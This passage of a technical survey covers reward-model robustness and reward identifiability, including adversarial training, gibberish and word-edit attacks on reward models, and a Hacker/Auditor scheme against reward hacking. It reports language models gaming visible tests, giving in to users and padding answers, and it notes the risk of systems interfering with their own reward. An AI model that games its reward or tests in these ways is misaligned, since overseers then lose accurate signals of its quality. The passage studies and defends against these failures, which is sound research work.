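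The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training. About 1,000 adversarial pairs worked best, and adding more made the resulting language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues think this happens because the pairs are too alike and the reward model overfits to them.

After two rounds the attack no longer worked, but the reward model could still have had serious errors. The attacker relies on R₂'s scores to identify bad answers. Suppose both reward models give a terrible answer a score of 2. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward for producing it is 2 − 20 = −18, so training makes the attacker less likely to produce that answer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss errors that all the reward models share.

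### Errors that a search can miss

A search limited to readable answers can also miss a very large space of other inputs. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, studied a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. They ran two automated searches that were free to produce meaningless text, and compared the results with answers written by GPT-5, which averaged 17.5 points. The meaningless texts from the first search averaged 33.6 points, and 97.6 per cent of them outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Those from the second search averaged 43.8, and all of them outscored GPT-5's answer. A reward model built on a different language model had the same weakness.

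Random text averaged −3.4 points and never outscored GPT-5. The reward model scores nearly all gibberish correctly and a tiny part of it very wrongly, so labelling random strings would almost never reveal the errors. Anyone shown the high-scoring texts could label them correctly, so this is a support gap, and adversarial training should be able to shrink it. Zhang and colleagues leave that test to future work. Their searches also had no penalty for drifting from normal language. Policy training usually has one, which makes such text much less likely to appear.

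Correcting one kind of error doesn't reliably correct others. For *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, researchers at the University of Waterloo trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on damaged answers. They misspelled or duplicated words, swapped tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), or inserted an unrelated sentence. Such damage should never improve an answer, so the training can penalise the reward model whenever the damaged answer scores higher than the original, without anyone labelling the answers. Another version adds noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model.

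The researchers then attacked each reward model on 100 prompts whose answers it already ranked correctly. Most of the attacks use a search that edits a rejected answer for up to 512 steps and succeeds if that answer scores higher than the preferred one. The sentence attack succeeds if adding an irrelevant sentence raises the score of a good answer. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

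| Training | Spelling and word edits | Token swaps chosen using the model's gradients | Plausible word substitutions | Inserted sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Spelling and word edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Token swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
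| All four | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

Each kind of training helped most against its own attack, and the combination was the best or joint best against three of the four attacks. Plausible word substitutions, which none of the training used, still succeeded 97 per cent of the time, though they took an average of 83 steps, up from 49. The 97 per cent figure may slightly overstate the problem, because the test assumes that a rejected answer is still worse after dozens of substitutions.

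The researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter language models against reward models of the same size. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the language model trained with the combined method 46.3 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 42.6 per cent, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1 and 39.9 per cent. These gains are modest, but the combined method's language models also drifted less. A more heavily trained reward model predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one but also produced better language models. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a reward model will be when answers are optimised against it.

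### Recognising exploits

In Beigi and colleagues' contest between a Hacker and an Auditor, the Auditor is a classifier that works from the frozen reward model's internal activations, and the Hacker learns to score highly without alerting it. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good, so the program needs a way to choose which ones to label as exploits. It uses

S = (1 − C) × G

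G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected answer 1 and the Hacker's answer 4, G is 2. C compares directions in the reward model's activations, and is close to 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred answer does. With G = 2, the Hacker's answer gets S = 1.6 and looks suspicious if C is 0.2, but gets only S = 0.2 if C is 0.9. This rule of thumb could wrongly flag an answer that is good in an unusual way as an exploit.

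During policy training, the reward R becomes R × A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine and γ is 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine answer with the average A keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and an exploit with the average A keeps 4 per cent.

Multiplying rewards in this way lowers them only if they are positive. If an exploit has a reward of −2, multiplying by 0.04 raises it to about −0.1, so the Auditor would encourage the exploit. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine where zero is, so the engineer has to set it. The high-scoring answers in this experiment had rewards of about 0.9, so the problem doesn't affect them.

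The experiments covered three known failures: giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, writing needlessly long answers, and passing visible software tests without solving the problem. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, which shows how much of the benefit comes from the data alone. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Gives in to user (%) | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Games the tests (%) | Solves hidden tests (%) |
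| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Adversarial retraining reduced all three failures, but the language model still gamed the tests about a third of the time. Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor did better because it works throughout policy training, whereas retraining is a one-time fix. But they freeze the Auditor before policy training begins, so the adjusted reward is also a fixed function that a policy could learn to exploit. A more likely explanation is that the Auditor trained against a Hacker that kept adapting to it, while the reward model was retrained only once. The experiment doesn't test how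 well several rounds of retraining would have worked.

The Auditor also generalised to some failures outside its training. When trained only on giving in to users, it cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced gaming of tests only from 61 to 48 per cent. This is mildly encouraging because a search may not have to find separately each of the hundred styles of harmful answer in Fluri and colleagues' result.

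It is less clear whether the errors here were estimation errors. If annotators prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that favours agreement has learned their preferences correctly, and more of their labels won't remove that bias. The Auditor's examples of genuine answers were preferred answers that had also passed task-specific checks, such as for correctness. Those checks are a second source of data and may account for some of the improvement. Beigi and colleagues say that flaws in the preference data may need a different remedy.

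### Pessimism without new labels

Another approach collects no new labels and lowers the scores of answers that the search exploits. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and adjust it to minimise

(average reward of best-of-64 answers − average reward of reference answers) + β × (error in predicting the recorded preferences)

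At each step, the program lowers the winning answer's score relative to an ordinary answer's. The second term keeps the reward model consistent with the recorded preferences, and a larger β makes the model less pessimistic.

They tested this on summaries written by a one-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger language model, chose these summaries over ones written by people.

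| Reward model | With a penalty on drift | Without a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism made the penalty unnecessary, which is impressive because the ordinary reward model did so badly without it. But the best pessimistic result was barely better than the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a penalty. The gain was clearer on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where pessimism reached 98.3 per cent, compared with 91.8 for the usual combination and 95.0 for the best alternative.

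Among rewards that fit the recorded comparisons about equally well, pessimism favours those that give low scores to the answers the search chose. This protects against overrated answers, but it doesn't distinguish good unfamiliar answers from bad ones and lowers the scores of both. For this reason, Xu and colleagues' guarantee compares their method only with policies that the data cover. A human label on an unfamiliar answer would show whether it is good or bad. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) also uses no new labels. Its method gives answers less weight in policy training if a small change in the reward model could reverse their reward signal.

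### Asking about imagined behaviour

One of Reddy and colleagues' 2019 tests of ReQueST, which used a planner, is the clearest demonstration that chosen queries can close a support gap. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap in the upper right of a square. It started in the lower left during training and rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right. A simulated user who knew the true reward answered the queries.

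Reward models trained only on positions the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST could query the user about any position. Its first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, because the reward model had wrongly extrapolated high reward to positions further past the goal. The user's labels corrected this, and further queries located the trap. The final reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

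ReQueST's advantage depended on the test environment being different from the training environment. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than methods that collected labels on real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. The most useful queries in the navigation task were those on which the reward models disagreed, while in a car-racing game they were the low-reward queries, which showed the car leaving the road.

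*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later tried ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the program could learn its dynamics. A contractor then spent ten hours drawing reward curves, first for 500 short clips of imagined random behaviour and then for 200 clips that the program had optimised for very high or very low predicted reward.

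The resulting agent collected two apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learner given the true rewards collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and all of its unsafe events during training were mistakes by the contractors. Performance levelled off after about 250 reward curves. The main comparisons always include the optimised clips, so they don't show how much the adversarial round contributed.

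Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to draw reward curves that rose as the agent got closer to an apple. A planner that maximised this reward would walk up to an apple and stand beside it forever. More labels would not have corrected this mistake, because contractors following the same rule would still have given the highest reward to standing beside the apple. The researchers fixed the problem by hard-coding a bonus of 100 points for moments when a nearby apple suddenly disappeared, which usually meant that the agent had eaten it.

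Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise unsafe states. They think this is reasonable for current tasks, but warn that future systems may interfere with their own reward in ways people can't recognise.

### Judges that share the ambiguity

Whether an experiment can detect an error depends on who judges the result as well as on who supplies the corrections.

| Experiment | Source of the corrections | Judge of the result |
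| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddy and colleagues | A simulated user who knows the true reward | The true reward |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Contractors following a written rule | Counts of apples and unsafe events |
| Bukharin and colleagues, simulated | Disagreement between reward models | The reward model that labelled the original data |
| Bukharin and colleagues, existing preference data | Disagreement between reward models | Two language models and a reward model |
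| Damaged answers | The rule that damage can't improve an answer | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Beigi and colleagues | The Hacker's answers, filtered by S | Known answers, answer length, hidden tests and two GPT models |
| Xu and colleagues | None | Qwen-2.5-32B for summaries; the model that supplied the preferences for film reviews |

Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of q + t, where q is the substance of an answer and t is how confident it sounds. People may value confidence, or they may value only substance and be misled by a confident tone. Both explanations predict the same labels for every pair of answers, so they are observationally equivalent, and an adversarial search that uses these raters can't determine which is correct.

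Suppose policy training lowers substance by 1 and raises confidence by 2. A judge that learned from similar raters prefers the new answer 73 per cent of the time. If people value only substance, the answer has got worse even though the score has improved. Perfect adversarial training wouldn't change this, because the reward model would already agree with the raters about every answer.

Simulated experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter specifies the true reward. They can therefore show that a method recovers the simulated labeller's reward, but not that a human labeller's choices reflect what people want. Tests with known answers can detect a shared bias, as the test for giving in to users does, but only if someone thinks to look for it.

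Some attack results suggest that a model used as a judge can share a reward model's weaknesses. Bukharin and colleagues attacked a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama. People judged 83 per cent of the attacks successful, but a 405-billion-parameter Llama model judged only 24 per cent successful. DeepSeek-R1, from a different developer, judged 71 per cent successful. The Llama judge also confirmed 99 and 82 per cent of the claimed successes against the other two reward models, neither of which is built on Llama. The shared Llama base may not fully explain these differences, since the gibberish inside long answers used against the Llama-based model could be harder to notice than the repeated prompts or missing punctuation used against the others.

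## Experiments that vary the dynamics or the discount factor

Watching the expert in a second environment can sometimes distinguish rewards that no search within the first environment could tell apart. In simulations, learners that see an expert in several environments usually learn rewards that work better in new ones. Choosing the environments carefully can reduce the number of demonstrations needed several-fold, though in some tests it worked no better than random choice. Almost all the experts in these tests are programs with one fixed reward, so it is less clear how well the methods would work with people.

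### Early transfer tests

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to produce a reward that would still work after the dynamics changed. Their discriminator scores each step using g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g and h are learned functions of the state. The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the shaping that the demonstrations do not determine. The learner discards h and keeps g as the reward.

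If a single unrestricted function of states and actions replaces this sum, training drives it towards the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. In the two-state environment, that logarithm is the short-sighted reward table with v = 0 everywhere. Fu and colleagues found that such a reward often just encourages the agent to copy the expert, even where copying no longer works.

They tested the method on random environments with 16 states, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. Because this reward depended only on the state, restricting g to states supplied the information that the demonstrations lacked. In a larger test, they changed the layout of a maze after training, and no version except the state-only one consistently reached the goal.

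In another test, Fu and colleagues trained a reward on a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and then disabled two of its legs. Their result has been hard to reproduce. When *f-IRL* (2020) reran their method on the ant, the score was lower than the published one, so that paper uses the published score in its comparison.

### Checking the rank condition

Rolland and colleagues let the reward also depend on the action and used additional experts to identify it. Their learner is given each expert's policy, so these experiments test identification without sampling error.

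The first experiment used 100 randomly generated environments, each with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank condition for two experts requires a rank of 2 × 18 − 1 = 35, and the rank was 35 in every environment. This is encouraging, but environments with more structure are a harder test, because random transition probabilities are unlikely to line up in a way that hides part of the reward.

One example is a grid of 100 squares. The agent picks a direction, but with probability α it moves to a random neighbouring square instead. Observing two experts with the same discount factor, one facing α = 0.4 and the other α = 0.2, was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. So was observing two experts with the same α and different discount factors. The edges of the grid matter in the second case because an agent that walks into one stays where it is. If the grid were coloured like a chessboard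 and wrapped around, every move would change the colour of the agent's square, and the condition would fail as it does for a chess knight.

Rolland and colleagues then added wind from one of four directions, which pushes the agent one extra step. The state now includes the wind, so there are 400 states. No number of experts can identify the reward, because the next wind is random and the agent can't influence it. Experts who faced different wind distributions still narrowed it down. After the fourth, further experts revealed nothing new, and the learned reward produced the right policy under wind distributions that the learner hadn't seen.

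Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number four comes from the four wind directions. This makes sense because any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four independent ones. But the experts differ only in which wind is likely to come next. A given move in a given wind has the same effect for all of them, so comparing them can't reveal shaping that depends only on position. The learned reward is therefore safe under new winds but could fail if the agent's moves changed.

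The paper's last example is a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The state is the firm's capital and productivity, with 20 levels of each, and productivity varies regardless of what the firm does. With two firms facing productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, the rank was 552, below the required 799. That leaves 248 independent changes to the reward, including the usual constant, that have no effect on either firm's behaviour. Even so, the transfer condition held for a third environment with shocks of 0.6, so the learner could predict how a firm would invest there without knowing its full reward.

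Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. This assumption removed all 248 ambiguities. The enlarged matrix had rank 803, the highest possible, and the learner recovered the weights exactly, with no undetermined constant. The assumption was true in this model by construction, but a real manager might also care about avoiding layoffs, which none of the three features describes.

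In practice the learner may have to estimate the dynamics, and a small error can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the matrix's singular values, which measure how close it is to losing rank. The smallest is always zero because of the added constant. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one (in the spectral norm), the rank condition holds for the true matrices as long as

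second smallest singular value > ε √(2|A|) × (larger discount factor)

In the two-state environment with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the second smallest singular value is 0.33, so the learner can tolerate errors of up to 0.18. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, that singular value is 0.0075, so the errors must stay below about 0.004. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the second pair requires roughly 1,900 times as much data about the dynamics.

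### Letting the learner choose

A learner can search for environments in which its current reward would lead to bad behaviour, rather than for single inputs. It can then ask the expert to act in those environments.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) describe how a learner can choose the environment for a demonstration. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest average loss across the rewards it still considers plausible. It then picks the environment where this loss is highest. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. If the agent can open both, it loses very little by not knowing which is right. If opening one door locks the other, every policy loses 0.5 on average, so the learner would ask for a demonstration there.

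They first tried this in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could move the walls. An expert in a fixed maze always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the other two. When the learner chose the mazes, it found all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Randomly placed walls did worse in the examples they show, partly because the walls sometimes cut the expert off from the goals.

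For larger tasks, they combined the idea with Fu and colleagues' method. The learner estimates one reward from each environment separately and another from all the demonstrations together. It then picks the environment where the combined reward does worst according to the separate ones. This resembles the searches for disagreement between reward models. Each method used 50 demonstrations. The table gives the scores in environments where the expert had never acted, on a scale where the expert's performance is 100 and a random policy's is 0.

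| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward learned in chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward learned in random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Adversarial imitation, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Direct copying of actions, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

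Averaged over the four tasks, random environments scored 14 points higher than a single environment, and choosing the environments added another 6. Choosing them helped in the maze and in Swimmer. Random environments scored slightly higher in the other two tasks, but within the margin of error. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions beat every learned reward, apparently because the changes to gravity and to the swimmer's body made too little difference to require planning again.

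More demonstrations from a single maze barely improved the learned reward. With chosen mazes, performance rose until the learner had seen about 25 demonstrations, then levelled off at around 65 per cent of the expert's. Some of this gain may have come from shrinking the equivalence class, and some from closing support gaps, because a new wall also sends the expert to places it would otherwise rarely visit. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found the underlying reward-learning method unstable, which could have held back either learner.

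Villin and colleagues controlled the differences between environments more carefully. They built sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and measured how much could be learned about the reward from each environment but not from the others. When all ten were equivalent, every method did about equally well. They also built evenly varied sets, in which the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and uneven sets. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the loss in the worst of these environments, multiplied by 100.

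| Where the expert acts | Evenly varied set | Uneven set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Largest information gain, after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Largest information gain from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

In the evenly varied sets, nearly all the benefit came from variety alone, and visiting the environments in turn was almost as good as choosing between them. In the uneven sets, visiting them in turn wasted many demonstrations on environments that revealed much the same thing. A learner that copied the expert's actions from one environment in these sets had a loss of 20.0, about the same as one that learned a reward from all ten in turn. Choosing environments by information gain cut the loss by about a third.

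The headline result, up to five times fewer demonstrations, matches a test with 100 mazes. In that test, the learner without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the version without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one.

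The learner in that test often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-regularised expert in such a maze moves at random, so the learner can infer that no reachable square is better than any other. Kleine Buening and colleagues say these mazes yield no information, and their rule tends to avoid them because all policies do about equally well there. Villin and colleagues are right that the mazes are informative if the expert follows the softmax formula. But a person who can't reach a goal might search for a gap in the walls or give up, and the learner would misread this as a preference for certain squares.

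### A teacher who knows the reward

Larian and colleagues study a teacher who already knows the true reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. Their program lists every constraint on the reward that feedback in the training environments could provide. For example, if the teacher prefers a ten-step detour to crossing a lava square, the penalty for the lava must be larger than the total penalty for the extra steps. The program repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints until it has covered them all. It then selects individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

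They tested it on 50 layouts of a simple gridworld and 50 of a gridworld with lava, keeping 10 of each for the final test. The learned rewards led to no loss in the unseen simple layouts and almost none in the unseen lava layouts, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used. Random selection with the same number of queries led to larger losses in both and covered only a small fraction of the constraints. It also used more environments. With demonstrations in the simple gridworld, it used an average of 5.2, compared with 4.3 for their method.

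With little data, demonstrations narrow down the reward more than comparisons do, but this advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows and reverses with unlimited data. In one gridworld, a single demonstration left only a small range of possible rewards, while comparisons took 15 to 20 queries to reach a similar range. Corrections and emergency stops still left a wide range after 20 queries.

Which type of feedback works better also depends on the task. In the lava gridworld, emergency stops worked better than comparisons when the program chose feedback at random. The teacher stops the agent when it is about to enter lava, whereas two randomly chosen paths rarely differ in how much lava they cross.

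A learner searching for its own mistakes couldn't follow this procedure, because it doesn't know which answers the teacher would give. The near-zero losses therefore show how much can be learned from well-chosen environments, but they don't measure how well a learner could find such environments itself.

### Searching for environments where a written reward fails

Engineers who write a reward by hand usually test it in a few environments, find a new one where it fails, and revise it. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate the search for the next environment. Their program treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and trusts it only in the environments that the designer had in mind. For a written reward w̃ and a possible true reward w, it assumes

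P(w̃ | w, environments) ∝ exp( β × total true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces there )

where β measures how careful the designer is. A designer is therefore likely to write any reward that produces good behaviour in the environments at hand, however badly it would do elsewhere.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a self-driving car using only empty roads. The penalty for driving close to an obstacle could be anything, because it never affects the car's behaviour there. A program keeps a range of possible penalties and searches for the environment in which the designer's next revision would reveal most about the true one. A road with an obstacle in the car's lane would be a good choice. The designer sees how the car behaves there and revises the reward, and the program updates the range and searches again.

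This is adversarial search over environments instead of inputs. The program selects environments for the information they would provide, and these tend to be ones where the current reward fails. A test by He and Dragan used a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. The reward was a weighted sum of six features. With both simulated designers and robotics experts, the program found harder test cases and sped up the design process. The reward also improved faster in environments the designer hadn't seen.

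The simulated designers had a known true reward, so He and Dragan could measure the remaining error, but they had no such reference for the robotics experts. The search is limited to the environments available during development. If none of them contains an obstacle, the search can't reveal that the penalty is wrong. He and Dragan warn that a very different deployment environment could still cause unexpected failures.

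### Fixing the reward by assumption

Some transfer experiments use demonstrations from only one environment and remove the remaining ambiguity by assumption. Hao and colleagues did this in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment choices. The learner had to plan in an environment whose dynamics, discount factor and noise level differed from those of the expert's environment. They selected one reward from the equivalence class by fixing, in every state, the reward for giving no treatment.

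Such an assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a learner in the two-state environment assumes that the reward for staying is 0 in both states. Only one reward in the equivalence class fits this assumption, the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 10. A planner that uses this reward never leaves A once A's two actions swap effects.

Hao and colleagues say they study what happens after someone has chosen a reward from the class. They compare learning the reward first and then planning with doing both together. With the least expert data, doing both together cut the squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

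In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) similarly assume that the learner knows the average reward in each state under some fixed policy. Their experiments mainly test a remedy for support gaps. They simulate many users of a recommendation service, each with different tastes, and assume that a few shared patterns can describe everyone's choices. The learner can then use some users' behaviour to infer how others would choose in situations they never encountered.

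Tran and colleagues tested transfer by making the service show fewer items from each user's favourite genre, which pushed users into unfamiliar situations. For two methods that didn't pool data across users, the score fell by about 17 points for every extra 10 percentage points of time spent in such situations. Tran and colleagues' method, which did pool data, showed no clear drop. Pooling had closed much of the support gap but had not shrunk the equivalence class, because the users all acted in the same environment.

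### Experts who fit the model

None of these experiments used human demonstrations from several environments to learn a reward, and none involved a large language model. The only human participants were He and Dragan's robotics experts, who wrote rewards instead of demonstrating behaviour. Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition only in environments with at most 400 states. Kleine Buening and colleagues used more complex simulated robots, but nobody checked whether those environments were varied enough to identify the reward. Tran and colleagues say that tests on real behavioural data remain to be done.

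Real people might not follow the softmax formula. Rolland and colleagues allow other kinds of noise in their theorems, but they call it an open question whether those kinds describe real behaviour any better.

The assumption that the reward stays the same may be harder to defend. Finding two people with different discount factors and identical tastes sounds difficult. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose environment changes over time. This seems more realistic, but the person's tastes could change too.

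In a small environment, a learner might fail to detect that two experts have different rewards. Suppose the first expert has a discount factor of 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 for staying in B, as before, while the second has a discount factor of 0.5 and gets 1 for staying in A. A learner that assumes they share a reward can still solve the equations exactly. With the reward for staying in A set to 0, the solution gives rewards of −3.37 for moving to B, 1.37 for staying there and 3.75 for leaving. This reward fits both experts' behaviour but is wrong for both of them. In Rolland and colleagues' random environments, two experts give 90 equations in 36 unknowns, so a difference like this would usually leave the equations with no solution.

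## Evidence from preference labels that cannot settle the reward

A second environment has no obvious counterpart for a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, because the episode ends with that answer. There are no dynamics to vary and no future rewards to discount. If comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined, the missing evidence has to come from a new kind of question or from a rater who knows something different.

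### A free constant for each prompt

Adding the same number c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x does not change Bradley–Terry preferences, because they depend only on differences in reward. Since c(x) can be different for every prompt, the labels leave one constant per prompt undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that the differences are identifiable, provided that every pair of answers could appear in the data and that raters' preferences are unrelated to which pairs they rate.

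Suppose two answers to an easy question have true rewards of 3 and 2, and two answers to a hard one have −2 and −3. A reward below 0 means the answer is worse than no answer. Annotators prefer the better answer 73 per cent of the time in both cases. A reward model that gives both pairs scores of 3 and 2 fits the data perfectly.

This mistake is harmless if the system only has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling picks the same winner whatever the constant is. In policy training with the usual penalty on drift, which Liu and colleagues set out, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

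π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/τ )

where π_ref is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty. Adding c(x) multiplies this expression by the same factor for every answer, and the factor disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

The constant matters when someone compares scores from different prompts. Suppose a system refers a question to a person whenever its best answer scores below 0. It should refer the hard question above, but with the learned scores it would send the user a bad answer. A team that keeps only training examples with scores above 2 has the same problem. Comparing two language models by their average scores is safe if both answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel, but not if they answer different ones.

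Conversations are riskier than single answers because the model's replies become part of its later prompts. If training adds up the scores of all the replies, the model can raise its total by steering the conversation towards prompts with high free constants. The free constants for the weather carried the same risk for a planner that could influence the weather.

Liu and colleagues note that practitioners usually impose a normalisation. For example, setting the average score for each prompt to zero selects one reward from the equivalence class, but it adds no evidence that this reward is the right one. With this normalisation, the less bad of the two answers to the hard question would score 0.5, even though both are bad.

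### Letting annotators reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add the missing evidence by letting annotators reject all the answers they see. If rejection has a reward of 0, the reward of an answer is

R(x, y) = log P(choose y) − log P(reject all)

Suppose annotators choose the first of two answers 50 per cent of the time, choose the second 30 per cent and reject both 20 per cent, which gives rewards of 0.92 and 0.41. For another prompt the figures are 10, 6 and 84 per cent, which gives rewards of −2.13 and −2.64. The two rewards differ by 0.51 for each prompt, so comparisons alone would not distinguish the prompts.

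Rho and Lee's system draws answers in small batches and stops when one is acceptable. In their experiments, ordinary best-of-N accepted more than twice as many inadequate answers at N = 32 as at N = 1, and their system cut these failures by 70 per cent. Part of any such reduction comes from answering less often.

The information in the new label is easy to lose. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for an existing data set, HelpSteer2-Preference, could mark both answers as invalid, but its creators removed those examples. Rebalancing the data is also a mistake. If annotators reject 10 per cent of single answers on average and an engineer resamples the data so that half the labels are rejections, every reward falls by 2.2, and an answer that 80 per cent of annotators would accept gets a negative score.

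Rejections also don't put all prompts on one scale. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about a factual question than about a creative one, so a score of 1 means only that an answer exceeds the threshold for its own prompt by 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes having annotators compare answers to different prompts, because such answers tend to differ more in reward, which makes the labels more reliable. If a chain of these comparisons connected every prompt, it would also leave only one constant free. This assumes that people can judge a sonnet and a tax calculation on a common scale, which seems doubtful.

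*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that, if rewards are accessible only through pairwise comparisons, no meaningful numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. In that case, there would be no true constant to find. This view is reasonable for a system that only ranks answers, but less convincing for one that must decide whether to answer at all, because people have opinions about which answers are unacceptable.

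### Average quality and disagreement

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that every choice is equally noisy. If annotators split evenly, the model concludes that the two answers are equally good on average and can't record that people disagree more about one of them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is

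P = Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, and P is 76 per cent. Doubling all four numbers gives 2/√8, which is also 0.71. Adding the same amount to both means doesn't change it either. So comparisons can't determine the means and standard deviations. More labels will measure the 76 per cent more precisely, but they can't distinguish between these versions of the model, because all of them predict it.

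Fang and colleagues state the result for a single shift and scale across all the data. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own shift and scale. If a prompt has only two answers, one probability has to determine four numbers.

Their solution is to ask whether each answer clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. The probability of clearing bar k is qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ)/s). Writing zₖ for Φ⁻¹(qₖ) gives two equations in two unknowns, with the solution

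s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

With bars at 0 and 1, an answer that clears them 84 and 50 per cent of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. An answer that clears them 69 and 50 per cent of the time has r = 1 and s = 2. The two answers are equally good on average, but opinions of the second vary twice as much. A single bar would not be enough to determine r and s, because an answer with r = 2 and s = 2 clears a bar at 0 about 84 per cent of the time, the same as the first answer.

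These bars also remove the constants for individual prompts, provided that people apply the same bars to every prompt. Fang and colleagues prove an error bound with separate terms for the number of comparisons and the number of anchor labels (the answers to the two new questions). Collecting ten times as many comparisons shrinks only the first term.

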